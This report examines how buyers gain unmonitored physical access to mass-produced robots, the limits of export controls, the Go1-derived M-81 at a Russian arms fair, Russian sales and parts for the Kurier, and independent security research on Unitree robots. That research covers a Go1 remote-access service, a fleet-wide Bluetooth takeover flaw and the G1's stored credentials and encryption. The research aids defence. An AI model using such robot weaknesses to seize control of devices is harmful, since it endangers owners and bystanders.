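# Physical access to mass-produced robots: purchase through intermediaries, smuggling, reverse engineering and the limits of export controls

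## What a robot's owner can reach, and what export controls regulate

Legged robots are either two-legged humanoids or four-legged "robot dogs". Companies now build them by the thousand and sell them to laboratories, factories, shops and entertainers. Whoever buys one has physical access to it, meaning they can open, measure and alter it. This access is unmonitored if neither the maker nor the maker's government can observe what the buyer does with the robot.

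Governments worry about physical access to mass-produced robots for two reasons. Many robots are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Engineers can also recover some of the maker's knowledge by reverse engineering a robot, which means examining it to work out how it is built or behaves. States have tried to limit these risks with export controls, import bans and built-in locks. How well these measures can work depends on exactly what a buyer gets and what a control forbids.

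### How many machines there are

The research firm Omdia counted about 15,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, according to *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026). Two Chinese makers, Unitree and AgiBot, shipped more than 5,000 each, while Tesla and Figure AI in the United States shipped a few hundred or fewer each. Omdia's first estimate, which TechNode (2026) reported in January, was about 13,000 in total and 4,200 for Unitree.

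More humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, though estimates of the difference vary. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three of the competing figures. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) adds one from the market researcher IDC, and Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports the highest, from a Chinese industry committee. The newest figure, from December 2026, is more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research as cited in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

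| Counted by | Period | Humanoids shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | 2025 | about 15,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | January–June 2026 | about 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | January–June 2026 | over 22,000 |
| IDC | January–June 2026 | nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | January–June 2026 | over 30,000, Chinese makers only |
| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | January–June 2026 | over 40,000, China only |
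| Counterpoint Research | January–September 2026 | over 38,000 |

The half-year counts differ by a factor of two. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) complains in its *RFI Response* to a US government inquiry into robot imports that companies define robots differently and that nobody can independently verify the numbers they release. The two highest counts come from Chinese industry bodies, so the research firms' range of roughly 19,000 to 25,000 is probably safer. None of these totals includes robot dogs.

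Where the robots go matters at least as much. Counterpoint Research (2026) attributes over 60% of first-half shipments to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data. AgiBot's small X series is popular with Chinese firms that rent robots out for shows. Renting lawfully puts robots in the hands of people who never bought anything from the maker. China exported robots of all kinds to 148 countries and regions in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

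### What leaves the factory

CSET divides a robot's hardware into five systems: structure, actuation (the motors and gears that move the joints), power, computing and sensors. A typical humanoid has 20 to 30 or more motors, a battery of 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours, two to four depth cameras, microphones, and sensors for force and balance. All of this ships with the robot. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1, one of the best-selling humanoids, and found its main circuit board behind the chest cover, with an eight-core Rockchip processor and the memory and storage next to it.

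The software is on that storage, so the buyer receives it too. On the G1 it consists of a Linux operating system, open-source middleware (programs that pass messages between sensors, planners and motors) and about two dozen of Unitree's own services, including those that estimate the robot's posture and control its movement. Those two functions could hardly run anywhere but on the robot, because a robot that had to wait for a distant server at every step would fall over. *SoK*, a survey of humanoid security by Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), notes that walking and gripping often run on cycles shorter than 10 milliseconds.

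The same constraint determines where part of the AI has to run. A trained model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. If a robot uses a trained model to stay upright, that model has to be onboard, meaning that the robot stores the weights and runs the model itself. Slower functions can run elsewhere. Surve and colleagues place learning, status reporting and software updates in the cloud, and the G1's chat service kept a connection open to an outside server. Bigger models that turn camera images and instructions into movements could run onboard or remotely, depending on the product. A buyer therefore gets some of the maker's trained models, but the training data, the training programs and next year's version normally stay with the maker.

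Stored credentials are the keys and passwords a robot uses to unlock its own files or identify itself to the maker's servers. If every robot has the same key, someone who extracts it from one can use it on the others. Mayoral-Vilches found that one layer of encryption on the G1's configuration files used the same key in every G1. Another layer used identifiers from the individual robot's hardware, and he could not fully break it by studying the files. He works for Alias Robotics, a robot-security company with an interest in finding problems, but he also rates the G1's protection as probably the most elaborate he has seen in a commercial robot, so the shared key was not a sign of a careless product.

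The last component is the link to the maker. The robot's end of it ships to the buyer, but the servers at the other end do not. The G1 works with a phone app and Unitree's cloud services, and Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, observed it sending sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without telling its operator. Privacy researchers object to this for good reason, but such a link is also the maker's main means of observing a robot after the sale, and it works only while the robot is online.

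All this moves the security boundary, the line an attacker must not cross if a system is to stay protected. For a model on a company's own servers, that boundary surrounds a guarded building and network. Surve and colleagues call humanoids "perimeter-less assets" because people can walk up to them in hospitals, factories and public places. Once the maker has sold a robot, the boundary has to lie inside the machine, in its chips and encryption, because the possible attacker owns everything else. Makers differ a good deal in how well they have prepared for this. The three humanoids that Surve and colleagues scored for security maturity ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%, and *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes similar unevenness among robot dogs.

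### Three routes to unmonitored access

The simplest way to get a robot is to buy it lawfully through an intermediary, such as a reseller, distributor or trading company. The maker knows the intermediary and perhaps the first customer, but loses track of the robot after later sales. If the robot needs no export licence and the final user is not on a restricted-party list, every one of these sales may be legal.

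Smuggling means making a transfer that a rule forbids by lying about the goods, the destination or the user. Officials use the term "diversion" when goods go to a user or country other than the declared one. Diversion can begin with a sale that looked proper, so whether a transaction counts as a purchase or as smuggling often depends on what the intermediary knew and what was written in the paperwork.

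The remaining route is to examine the robot without moving it. A university or factory buys it lawfully and keeps it, and the person who examines it there may be an employee, a contractor, a visiting researcher, or an official whom the customer cannot refuse. Customs officers see nothing because nothing crosses a border, and an inspector who checks on the robot will find it at the location given in the paperwork.

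### Five things to gain

People who discuss the "theft" of a robot tend to run together several aims that need different things.

Copying the design is the most familiar way to exploit possession of a robot. A sample makes the design quicker to work out, but it doesn't provide the means to manufacture the parts. Cheung (2025), in testimony to a US congressional commission on China, described parts that are hard to make. Among them are planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push along a line and are used in the arms and thighs of humanoids. Anyone can buy one and measure it, but making high-precision screws takes dozens of machining steps, special machines and skilled workers. Japanese and European firms held about 90% of the Chinese market for planetary roller screws in 2022, seven years after China made robot parts a national priority. Such leads do shrink.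 One Japanese firm had 80% of the world market for a kind of precision gear, but Suzhou Green Harmonic, a Chinese maker of these gears, had reached about 26% of the Chinese market by the time Cheung testified.

Extracting secrets means getting out what the robot stores, such as software, model weights or credentials. Unlike a mechanical part, these can be reproduced without a factory, and a copy works as well as the original. Mayoral-Vilches writes that an attacker with physical access to a G1 "could potentially" extract software and cryptographic keys. He inferred this from the hardware, and deliberately published nothing about how he first got into his own robot.

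Someone may instead be looking for a fleet-wide flaw, a weakness present in every unit of the same design. Finding one in a single robot reveals a weakness in thousands of others, including those that belong to other people. The maker can fix such a flaw with an update if it learns of it, so it matters whether the finder reports the flaw or keeps it secret.

Tampering differs from the other aims because the altered robot has to go back into service. Even one altered robot may be very useful to the person who tampered with it if it works in the right laboratory or power station, though it would be useless to them in a distant warehouse. They therefore need access to a particular robot and have to alter it in a way its users won't notice. Surve and colleagues point out that the usual detection methods often miss changes made beneath the ordinary software.

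A buyer may also want to use the robot as it is, to carry loads or a weapon or to inspect buildings, and may never open it. This is the only one of the five aims for which the number of robots is nearly always decisive. A location lock, which disables a machine when someone moves it or uses it outside its approved place, addresses this aim more directly than the other four.

### What export controls regulate

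An export control is a rule set by the country a product leaves. The American system is the best documented, and most of its instruments have counterparts elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the Commerce Control List, which names the dual-use technologies subject to control, and EAR99, a residual class for items that the regulations cover but the list does not name. Most EAR99 goods need no licence for most buyers, but the class includes potentially sensitive technologies, according to the report.

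An exporter may need government permission, called an export licence, before sending a listed item abroad. This depends on the item, the destination, the user and the purpose. Sharing know-how can also require a licence, which is relevant when a robot is examined at a customer's premises. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the system, denied only three of 482 licence applications to release controlled technology and know-how to Chinese nationals.

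Restricted-party lists cover only the parties they name, which is their obvious weakness. The best known is the Entity List of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Sales to a company on it may need a licence even for goods that anyone else could buy freely. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, BIS issued a rule in September 2025 that would extend the restrictions to any firm at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Even in force, the rule would help only where an exporter can find out who owns the buyer. A shell company, which is a registered company with little or no business of its own, can hide its owners.

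Controls also apply to goods after export. The 2018 statute underlying the US system covers "the export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of items under US jurisdiction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls*. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. If a distributor in one foreign country buys a controlled American machine and sells it to a buyer in another, that sale may also need US permission, even though the seller is not American and the machine is already outside the United States.

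Governments check end users to learn whether the controls work in practice. The Commerce Department OIG (2026), the department's internal auditor, describes two kinds of check. A pre-licence check takes place before shipment and establishes whether the buyer is genuine. For a post-shipment verification, specialists search shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports for risky cases, which export control officers then follow up. The OIG found that officers verify less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year, although the share of risky shipments they reach should be higher because they choose suspicious cases.

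The State Department runs a comparable programme for arms exports. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that less than a third of the cases the department closed in fiscal 2025 ended unfavourably. Officials selected these cases for risk too, so the figure can't be applied to arms exports as a whole.

Foreign availability is one limit on export controls that applies to robots in particular. A control is weaker when buyers can get a comparable item from another country. TechNode (2026) reported in August that Chinese manufacturers accounted for more than 97% of the humanoids in the lowest of the half-year counts, so an American licence requirement for complete humanoids would cover only a small share of the supply. Foreign availability does much less to weaken China's own export controls on legged robots, of November 2026.

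The other limit is that a rule about shipping goods barely covers services, such as the part of a robot's intelligence that stays on a server. Regulators have begun to close this gap for computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces a rule on the remote use of advanced AI chips, adding to the existing restrictions on shipping them.

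Unlike an export control, an import ban keeps a product out of the country that imposes it. It doesn't stop people elsewhere from buying the same product and taking it apart. Export controls are meant to prevent harmful uses of a machine by its buyer, whereas import bans are mostly meant to protect the buyer from the machine or its maker. According to Chan, the July 2026 US import ban on new foreign-made robots appears to allow existing robots to remain in use and previously approved models to remain on sale.

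### One robot or a thousand

A small calculation shows why the five aims put such different demands on a control. Suppose that screening stops 99% of attempts to obtain a controlled robot (an invented figure), that each attempt is for one unit, and that attempts succeed or fail independently. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of obtaining at least one robot is about 63%. After 300 attempts, it is about 95%.

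If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a buyer who wants 1,000 robots would need about 100,000 attempts on average, too many to go unnoticed. Screening would probably fail to keep a determined state from getting a single robot into its laboratory, but it could still keep that state from equipping a military unit.

Stricter screening would make robots harder to get, but getting one would still take far fewer attempts than getting a thousand. If screening stopped 99.9% of attempts, 100 attempts would give about a 10% chance of getting at least one robot, and 1,000 attempts would give about a 63% chance. Getting a thousand robots would take about a million attempts.

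Real attempts are not independent, so the illustration may overstate or understate the difficulty of getting robots through. An intermediary who has got one robot through will probably get the next one through, and can order fifty at a time, which makes large numbers easier to obtain than the illustration suggests. But one seized shipment can expose everyone connected with it and put their names on a list. There is also no good way to replace the invented 99% with a measured rate, because officials are least likely to hear about the attempts that succeed.

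The calculation also assumes that an export control applies. If a robot is on open sale and needs no licence, a buyer can get it on the first attempt through an ordinary purchase.

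## A consumer robot dog at a Russian arms fair

In August 2022 the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published a video from Army-2022, an arms fair near Moscow that the Russian Defence Ministry sponsors. It showed a robot dog in a black cloth cover, with an RPG-26 anti-tank rocket launcher on its back. The exhibitor, a little-known company called Intellect Machines, had named it the M-81. The company told the agency that the robot could aim and fire weapons, carry ammunition, patrol and designate targets. It was also supposed to scout disaster areas and deliver medicine. Reporters noticed the same day that it looked just like the Go1, a robot that the Chinese company Unitree sold to consumers for $2,700.

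Nobody has published how Intellect Machines got its robot. It hardly needed a clever way, because anyone could order a Go1 online.

### How reporters recognised it

The tops of the robot's optical sensors stuck out of the cover, according to The Moscow Times. Overt Defense's *Russia's New Robot Dog, M-81, is Based on a Commercial Chinese Robot* (2022) pointed out that the sensors' shape and the robot's proportions matched those of a Go1 on sale on the Chinese marketplace AliExpress. *Chinese home bot passed off as combat robodog at Russia's Army 2022*, from the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, identified the octagonal head and the front cameras, which showed through the cloth.

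The M-81 is probably a Go1, but the identification rests on pictures, which can't rule out changes to the electronics inside. None of these reporters describes looking under the cover or reading a serial number. Still, the Go1's head is distinctive, several outlets reached the same conclusion, and the exhibitor gave no other account of where the robot came from. Its spokesperson told RIA Novosti only that the M-81 resembled a dog because of "bionics", meaning engineering that borrows from animals.

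The Go1 was unusually cheap for a walking robot. When it came out, IEEE Spectrum compared its $2,700 price with $74,000 for Spot, the robot dog made by the American company Boston Dynamics. Unitree's previous model had cost just under $10,000. The Insider found two versions of the Go1 on Unitree's website, at $2,700 and $3,500. The Moscow Times also mentions an AliExpress price of $420, so far below Unitree's that it may not have been for a complete robot. Even at Unitree's prices, a small company or a hobbyist could afford one, and a seller had little reason to ask what it was for.

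### The company that presented the M-81

The Insider looked up Intellect Machines in the Russian company register. The company had registered in April 2022, four months before the fair, at an ordinary apartment building in St Petersburg. Its head had previously run several companies that the tax service liquidated as non-functioning. A company like that is unlikely to have developed a walking robot from scratch in four months.

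These details fit only half of the definition of a shell company. Intellect Machines seems to have had little business of its own, but The Insider did not show that it was hiding a buyer or seller. A company trying to hide would be unlikely to show a robot to a state news agency at an arms fair. Intellect Machines may have wanted a customer or an investor. Its representatives said at the time that they planned to mass-produce the robot in Russia, according to www1.ru (2024), a Russian news site that also noted the likeness to the Go1.

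The Insider also found a Russian website, Robosobaka ("robot dog"), that sold the Go1. The company that owned the site belonged to New IT Project, a large supplier of ordinary computers to the Russian interior and emergencies ministries. Its contracts with the ministries were worth at least 2 billion roubles over four years. Intellect Machines could therefore have bought a Go1 without ordering from abroad, though this does not establish that Robosobaka was the seller.

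### What the display showed about military use

The Moscow Times describes a demonstration that consisted of the robot walking, lying down and spinning. The developers claimed that it could also aim and fire.

There were good reasons to doubt them. Unitree's specifications gave the Go1 a maximum load of 3 kg, a top speed of 17 km/h and a battery life of up to four hours. Customers reported speeds of 4 to 5 km/h and a battery life of between half an hour and a couple of hours. The Insider put the weight of a loaded RPG-26 at 4.7 kg, which would overload the robot, while The Moscow Times put it at up to 3 kg, the robot's limit. The Russian importer advised customers to take the robot out only "in sunny weather", because it had too little protection against water and dust. Hackers had found a way to interfere with its radio signal and immobilise it. Video bloggers who armed a Go1 found that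 it could fall over from a gun's recoil, or just from carrying the gun, but they did not try a rocket launcher.

So the M-81 was probably close to useless as a battlefield weapon. But the display showed that a company with no visible record in robotics could get hold of a current legged robot and present it as a Russian military product. Using the robot with little or no modification is the least demanding aim a buyer might have. Intellect Machines could also have opened its Go1 to study the design without Unitree being able to see it, but no evidence has appeared that it did.

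The Go1's weaknesses also reflected its low price. In July 2022, a month before the fair, Unitree had shown a larger robot dog, the B1, which could carry up to 80 kg and go into water.

### What Unitree could know

Unitree responded the day after the video appeared. Co-founder Chen Li said that all its products were for civilians and that it neither supported military applications nor was aware of any such use, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*. The company said it could not trace where the Go1 had come from, and blamed resellers.

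Unitree may well have been unable to trace this particular robot. A maker can record each robot's serial number and the distributor that received it, so if someone later reads the number off a robot, the maker can identify its first customer. Tracing the robot further depends on that customer's records and, after another resale, on the records of a business with which the maker may have no contract. A video of a robot under a cloth doesn't even show the serial number.

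Unitree could have found out more about how its robots generally reached Russia. Robosobaka was advertising the Go1 there under its own name, and reporters found the site within days. Unitree could have asked its distributors which of them supplied Robosobaka, and stopped selling to any that did. It is not publicly known whether Unitree tried.

The other possible source is an online link to the maker, like the one in Unitree's later G1 humanoid. Such a link can show that a robot is in use and roughly where it is, but not who bought it second-hand.

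"For civilian use only" describes what the seller intends. It restricts the buyer only if it is a term of the sale and somebody enforces it, and a maker that cannot identify the final buyer is in no position to do so. (Unitree's alleged ties to China's own military are a separate dispute.)

### The 2022 pledge against arming robots

Seven weeks after the fair, on 6 October 2022, Unitree signed an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. The other signatories were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) reproduces the full text.

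The companies promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to help others do so. They would review customers' intended applications "when possible" and explore technical features that could reduce the risk of weaponisation. They also asked policymakers to prohibit misuse and other companies to make similar promises. They said they did not object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves and enforce their laws.

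The letter does not mention the M-81. It refers to a small number of people who had publicised makeshift attempts to arm commercial robots, and Robert Playter, then head of Boston Dynamics, spoke to Axios about "individuals". This focus on individuals may explain why the companies promised so little about resale. A maker that sells through distributors can review their plans, but the review may show only that they intend to resell the robots. The letter does not require signatories to find out who the next buyer is, make their distributors ask, or cut off a distributor whose customers arm the robots. The companies also named no auditor or penalty.

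If Unitree knew nothing of the M-81, it would have kept this pledge even if it had signed a year earlier, because it neither armed the robot nor helped anyone else to. A company can fully keep the pledge while strangers arm its robots, as the signatories more or less conceded when they wrote that their commitment "alone is not enough".

The promise to review customers is also much easier for some signatories to keep than for others. A company that sells robots for $74,000 each can afford to talk to every buyer, but for one that sells them for $2,700 through an online marketplace, even a short conversation would use up much of the profit.

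### Newer Unitree models on sale in Russia

Four years later, Unitree robots were still openly on sale in Russia. On 4 August 2026 the distributor 3Logic Group announced that its robotics business, Robort, was adding two robot dogs, the A2, which walks on feet, and the A2-W, which has wheels at the ends of its legs, according to CNews' *Robort от 3Logic Group расширил портфель роботами Unitree A2 и A2-W* (2026). Three weeks earlier Robort had added the G1-D, a version of the G1 humanoid for collecting data and training AI models that control robots. CNews' *Robort от 3Logic Group расширил портфель моделью Unitree G1-D* (2026) lists 11 configurations of the G1-D and mentions universities and laboratories as possible users.

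3Logic is another name for New IT Project, which The Insider identified in 2022 as the parent company behind Robosobaka.

The new robot dogs are far more capable than the Go1. According to *Robo-dog Unitree A2-W Pro*, a listing by the Ukrainian shop 3DDevice, that model can carry about 25 kg while moving, roughly eight times the Go1's load, and climb steps 30 cm high. The shop's *Robo-dog Unitree A2 Pro* lists the A2 Pro for almost 2 million hryvnias, or tens of thousands of dollars. Buyers on both sides of the war can thus get the same models from a local dealer.

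Most of these robots probably do ordinary work. Banks and industrial companies in Russia are adopting the technology, according to Vedomosti's *Что значат для России ограничения на поставку китайских робособак* (2026), and in 2024 www1.ru described 3Logic's robot dogs on building sites. No published evidence connects Robort's 2026 models with the Russian army. But this civilian demand makes it hard for a manufacturer to spot an unusual order, because the same shipment can include robots for building sites and army units.

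### Whether any law forbade the sales

Whether the robots count as contraband depends on which country's law applies. China had no licence requirement in force for such robots in August 2026. *China restricts exports of robots and robotics software* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that a new Chinese rule covering certain legged robots and related software takes effect on 29 December 2026. The rule will require exporters to obtain a permit but will not ban exports completely, according to *У американских роботов китайские суставы. И теперь Пекин может перекрыть их поставки* (Antipov, 2026). In Russia, the distributor announced its new stock in the trade press, which suggests that it did not consider the robots contraband.

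American law is more restrictive. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and companies that Americans may not do business with. As of November 2024, OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* included New IT Project, with 3Logic Group as an alias and a warning of "secondary sanctions risk". This means the United States may also penalise foreigners, especially foreign banks, for significant dealings with the company.

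Because of such a listing, a Chinese company that sells robots to 3Logic, whether Unitree or a trader in between, might face US sanctions itself, even though the listing does not make the sale illegal in China or Russia. The United States sanctioned the Chinese supplier Beijing Deepcool Industries for its part in supplying over $1 million worth of high-priority goods to Russian companies, including New IT Project, according to a US announcement that the Ukrainian site UFPA reposted. High-priority goods are those on a list of items that Western governments consider especially useful to Russia's weapons industry.

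The A2 Pro also contains an Intel processor. A foreign machine with American parts can fall under US re-export rules, depending on how the parts are classified and how much of the machine's value they make up. No US authority appears to have ruled on this robot.

Russian companies have obtained over $108 million worth of Nvidia products since the invasion of Ukraine, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Companies Obtain $108 Million in Nvidia Products Despite Western Sanctions*, but they needed a network of intermediaries to get around Western export controls. By contrast, a buyer in 2022 could get a Go1 by ordering it online or through a Russian website. A lawful purchase was enough to put the robot on that stand, so smuggling isn't needed to explain how it got there.

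### The Kurier and its foreign parts

The M-81 attracted a great deal of attention for a robot with no known military record. The Kurier (also spelled Kuryer), a remote-controlled vehicle, is less well known abroad but has seen much more use. Unlike the M-81, it runs on tracks and was designed in Russia. It can carry up to 200 kg and reach 35 km/h, according to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet*. Engineers from the Siberian region of Buryatia began developing it in early 2024, with help from military bloggers and later from a pro-government organisation that finds funding for inventors.

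Russian forces use the Kurier, an unmanned ground vehicle, to carry supplies and as a weapon. The defence publication Janes has followed both uses. Fiorenza's *Russia shows more applications of Kuryer UGV* describes footage from spring 2026 of Kuriers towing a trailer, carrying a mortar and firing rockets. On 2 October 2026, Russian airborne troops dropped a Kurier equipped with a machine gun from a transport aircraft during an exercise.

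*Kurier UGV* (2026), an open-source investigation by the Ukrainian volunteer group InformNapalm, opens with that exercise. A pro-war Russian movement said in October 2024 that more than 50 Kuriers were in the combat zone, and another ten followed in June 2025. InformNapalm warns against adding these figures, because the two batches may overlap and outsiders don't know how many Kuriers have been lost.

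The investigation is mainly about parts. InformNapalm searched Russia's register of declarations of conformity, in which companies declare that a product meets the technical rules for sale. It found dozens of records that list NRTK KAPS, the Moscow company behind the Kurier, as the applicant and HD LED Technology of Shenzhen, China, as the manufacturer. They cover radio equipment, chargers, cameras and power supplies. One, from July 2025, covers 12,600 batteries.

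InformNapalm cautions that a declaration of conformity is not a customs record, so it doesn't prove that all 12,600 batteries reached Russia or that any were used in a Kurier. It also cautions that HD LED Technology may not be the real manufacturer. Another Russian company's declaration lists it as the maker of a sensor that matches a product in the catalogue of a different Chinese company, WitMotion.

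StateWatch, an anti-corruption research centre in Kyiv, published a report on Russian ground robots in spring 2026. According to Defence Blog, it includes import data showing that NRTK KAPS bought electric motors from HD LED Technology. Import data are better evidence of a delivery than a declaration of conformity, and here both link the same two companies. A marked part from a captured Kurier would be stronger evidence still. Both organisations are Ukrainian and want tighter sanctions, which is a reason to check their work, though much of it relies on Russian registers that others can consult.

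StateWatch counted 32 models of Russian ground robot, identified the manufacturers of 29, and found at least 20 types in combat against Ukraine. *Outsmarting the West* (www1.ru, 2026) misreports the 29 models with a known manufacturer as 29 models in serial production, whereas Defence Blog lists only three in serial production at a meaningful scale. Defence Blog puts output at only hundreds of robots a year and the robots' share of Russian military logistics at about 0.2%.

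Neither NRTK KAPS nor HD LED Technology is known to have publicly denied StateWatch's findings. www1.ru did not dispute them either, and its headline presents the makers' avoidance of sanctions as an achievement.

Avoiding the restrictions may not have taken much effort. Of the 20 manufacturers that StateWatch identified, 10 were under US sanctions, 9 under Ukrainian sanctions and 3 under EU sanctions. Most of the sanctioned manufacturers were older state defence plants whose robots see little use at the front. NRTK KAPS was under none of these sanctions, so a Chinese company that sold it motors in 2025 was not dealing with a sanctioned buyer. Motors and batteries of this sort also have many civilian uses.

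Defence Blog reports that some shipments to another Russian robot maker, GK Avanti, carried descriptions that obscured their contents. The published records for the Kurier, however, could all be explained by ordinary commercial orders. A licence rule for complete robots would not affect the Kurier, because its makers import components and build the robot themselves. StateWatch therefore recommends controls on the components, including motors, lithium batteries and programmable controllers. Most of them come from China, so such controls would need China's cooperation to have much effect.

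## Unitree robots opened by independent security researchers

In 2025 several security researchers published what they found inside Unitree robots, which anyone can buy. A government laboratory could study a robot in the same way but would have little reason to publish the results. The independent studies are therefore the best public evidence of what such a laboratory might learn.

### A remote-access service in the Go1

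Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who had earlier exposed flaws in DJI's drones, each had a Go1, the robot dog that was probably under the cloth at Army-2022. In March 2025 they reported that it contained a remote-access service that was missing from Unitree's documentation and started whenever the robot did. If the robot was online, anyone with the right access key could control it and reach other devices on the owner's network, according to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025). Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!) issued this entry for CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

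Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that people could see where Go1s were, and watch live video from those that were online, without logging in. Makris and Finisterre confirmed the flaw on each other's robots. They also found that robot dogs at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some point. According to CyberInsider, all three versions of the Go1 had the service, including the $8,500 version for research institutions.

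Unitree received a public warning on Twitter in December 2023, when the suspicion was still unconfirmed. It withdrew the key more than a year later, as heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* points out. The company acted within days after the researchers published their findings on 21 March 2025 and emailed it the next day.

In a statement in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree acknowledged a vulnerability but denied that it was a backdoor. It said it had not hidden the files and the service only let customers control their robots remotely. It blamed hackers for obtaining the key illegally and said an outside cloud provider had been responsible for storing it. Unitree had stopped making the Go1 about two years earlier, few units were online, and newer models used a different system. Unitree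 shut the service down on 29 March.

Makris told Axios that he could not tell whether Unitree had intended to spy or was guilty of "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". Owners were equally exposed in both cases, but carelessness seems more likely because any owner could find the files after logging in with the default password.

The service is also relevant to Unitree's claim that it could not trace the M-81. Unitree launched the service in October 2021, ten months before the arms fair. If the M-81 was a Go1 that had ever been online, Unitree may have been able to locate it. But the company says Go1s stay offline unless customers connect them, so it may not have been able to locate this one.

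### A wireless flaw in several models

Makris, Finisterre and another researcher, Konstantin Severov, later found a more serious flaw. An owner setting up a Unitree robot sends it the Wi-Fi details over Bluetooth. The robot encrypts this exchange with keys that are the same in every unit and does not properly check what it receives, so a stranger within Bluetooth range can take complete control. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected.

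AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) lists tested versions only for the Go2 and G1. The flaw extends to the other models because all Unitree models use firmware (the software built into a device) derived from the same code. This shared origin is described in NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Someone who studies a cheap robot dog can thus learn about a much more expensive humanoid.

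The researchers warned that one compromised robot could take over others nearby. Demonstrators at a hacking event in Shanghai later showed attacks spreading between robots, according to *Hacking Embodied AI* by the security company Recorded Future. The company expects a major incident with such robots in the next decade.

The researchers contacted Unitree about the flaw in May 2025, and in July the company indicated that a fix might take years. It then stopped replying, and they published their findings on 20 September. Nine days later Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not fixed the flaw.

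Publication put pressure on Unitree, but it also exposed the flaw to attackers before owners could repair it. Makris was particularly worried about Nottinghamshire Police in Britain, which was testing a Go2. He says the researchers tried to warn the force before publication and got no answer.

### The assessment of the G1

The most thorough public study of a Unitree robot is the G1 assessment by Alias Robotics, a Spanish company. Mayoral-Vilches wrote the full report, based on a G1 the company owned, and a shorter paper with Makris and Finisterre. He took the robot apart, copied its complete file system, studied the programs and recorded what they sent over the network.

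He found that the G1 used a version of its robotics middleware that had been out of support since May 2023, and that it stored credentials for Unitree's servers where any program on the robot could read them. The team ran an AI agent on the robot to look for weaknesses in those servers. The servers rejected an anonymous login, and the team chose not to use the robot's credentials to get in. The test therefore showed a possible route from one robot to Unitree's systems, but the team did not break into them.

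The configuration files, which determine which programs the robot starts and how it supervises them, were better protected. Mayoral-Vilches recovered the shared key to the outer layer of encryption, and the team checked it on several G1s. The inner layer, which is tied to the robot's hardware, withstood more than 500 attempts by static analysis (studying files without running them). The robot also generates new passwords each time it starts, and its main program blocked his attempts to observe it with debugging software.

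In the shorter paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the design "the most mature we have observed in commercial robotics". The full report rates it B+ in one chapter and B in the conclusions.

However, the robot has to read its own configuration to start, so the inner layer protects copied files better than it protects a running robot from its owner. Mayoral-Vilches expresses a similar reservation. The shorter paper also suggests that an exhaustive search might break the layer, though the team did not complete one. Even so, Mayoral-Vilches reconstructed much of the configuration from the main program and its logs.

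Both papers credit the G1 with having no hardcoded secrets, although both report a hardcoded key. The G1 may well be better protected than most commercial robots, but that is partly because the others are poorly protected.

Alias reported its findings to Unitree before publishing them. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree had ignored earlier disclosures and repeated attempts to contact it.

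### What the G1 sent to its maker

The G1's regular status messages give the maker some access to the owner's premises. Messages recorded over ten minutes in September 2025 contained battery readings, the robot's orientation, the positions and temperatures of its joints, and a list of running programs. Mayoral-Vilches found no way to opt out.

It is less clear whether the robot also sends sound and pictures. It had a camera, software for streaming video to the cloud, and microphones that recorded continuously without any visible sign. But the shorter paper says that the team could not confirm, in its limited inspection, that audio, video or maps of the surroundings left the robot. A caption in Recorded Future's overview nevertheless presents audio and video transmission as an established finding.

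The published numbers contradict each other, so they do not settle the matter. According to the full report, the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to another in ten minutes, or about 215 kilobytes in all. The report also gives transmission rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second, which would add up to more than 100 megabytes over the same period. If the byte counts are right, the robot sent far too little data for ordinary video, but much more than a few status messages of 4.5 kilobytes each.

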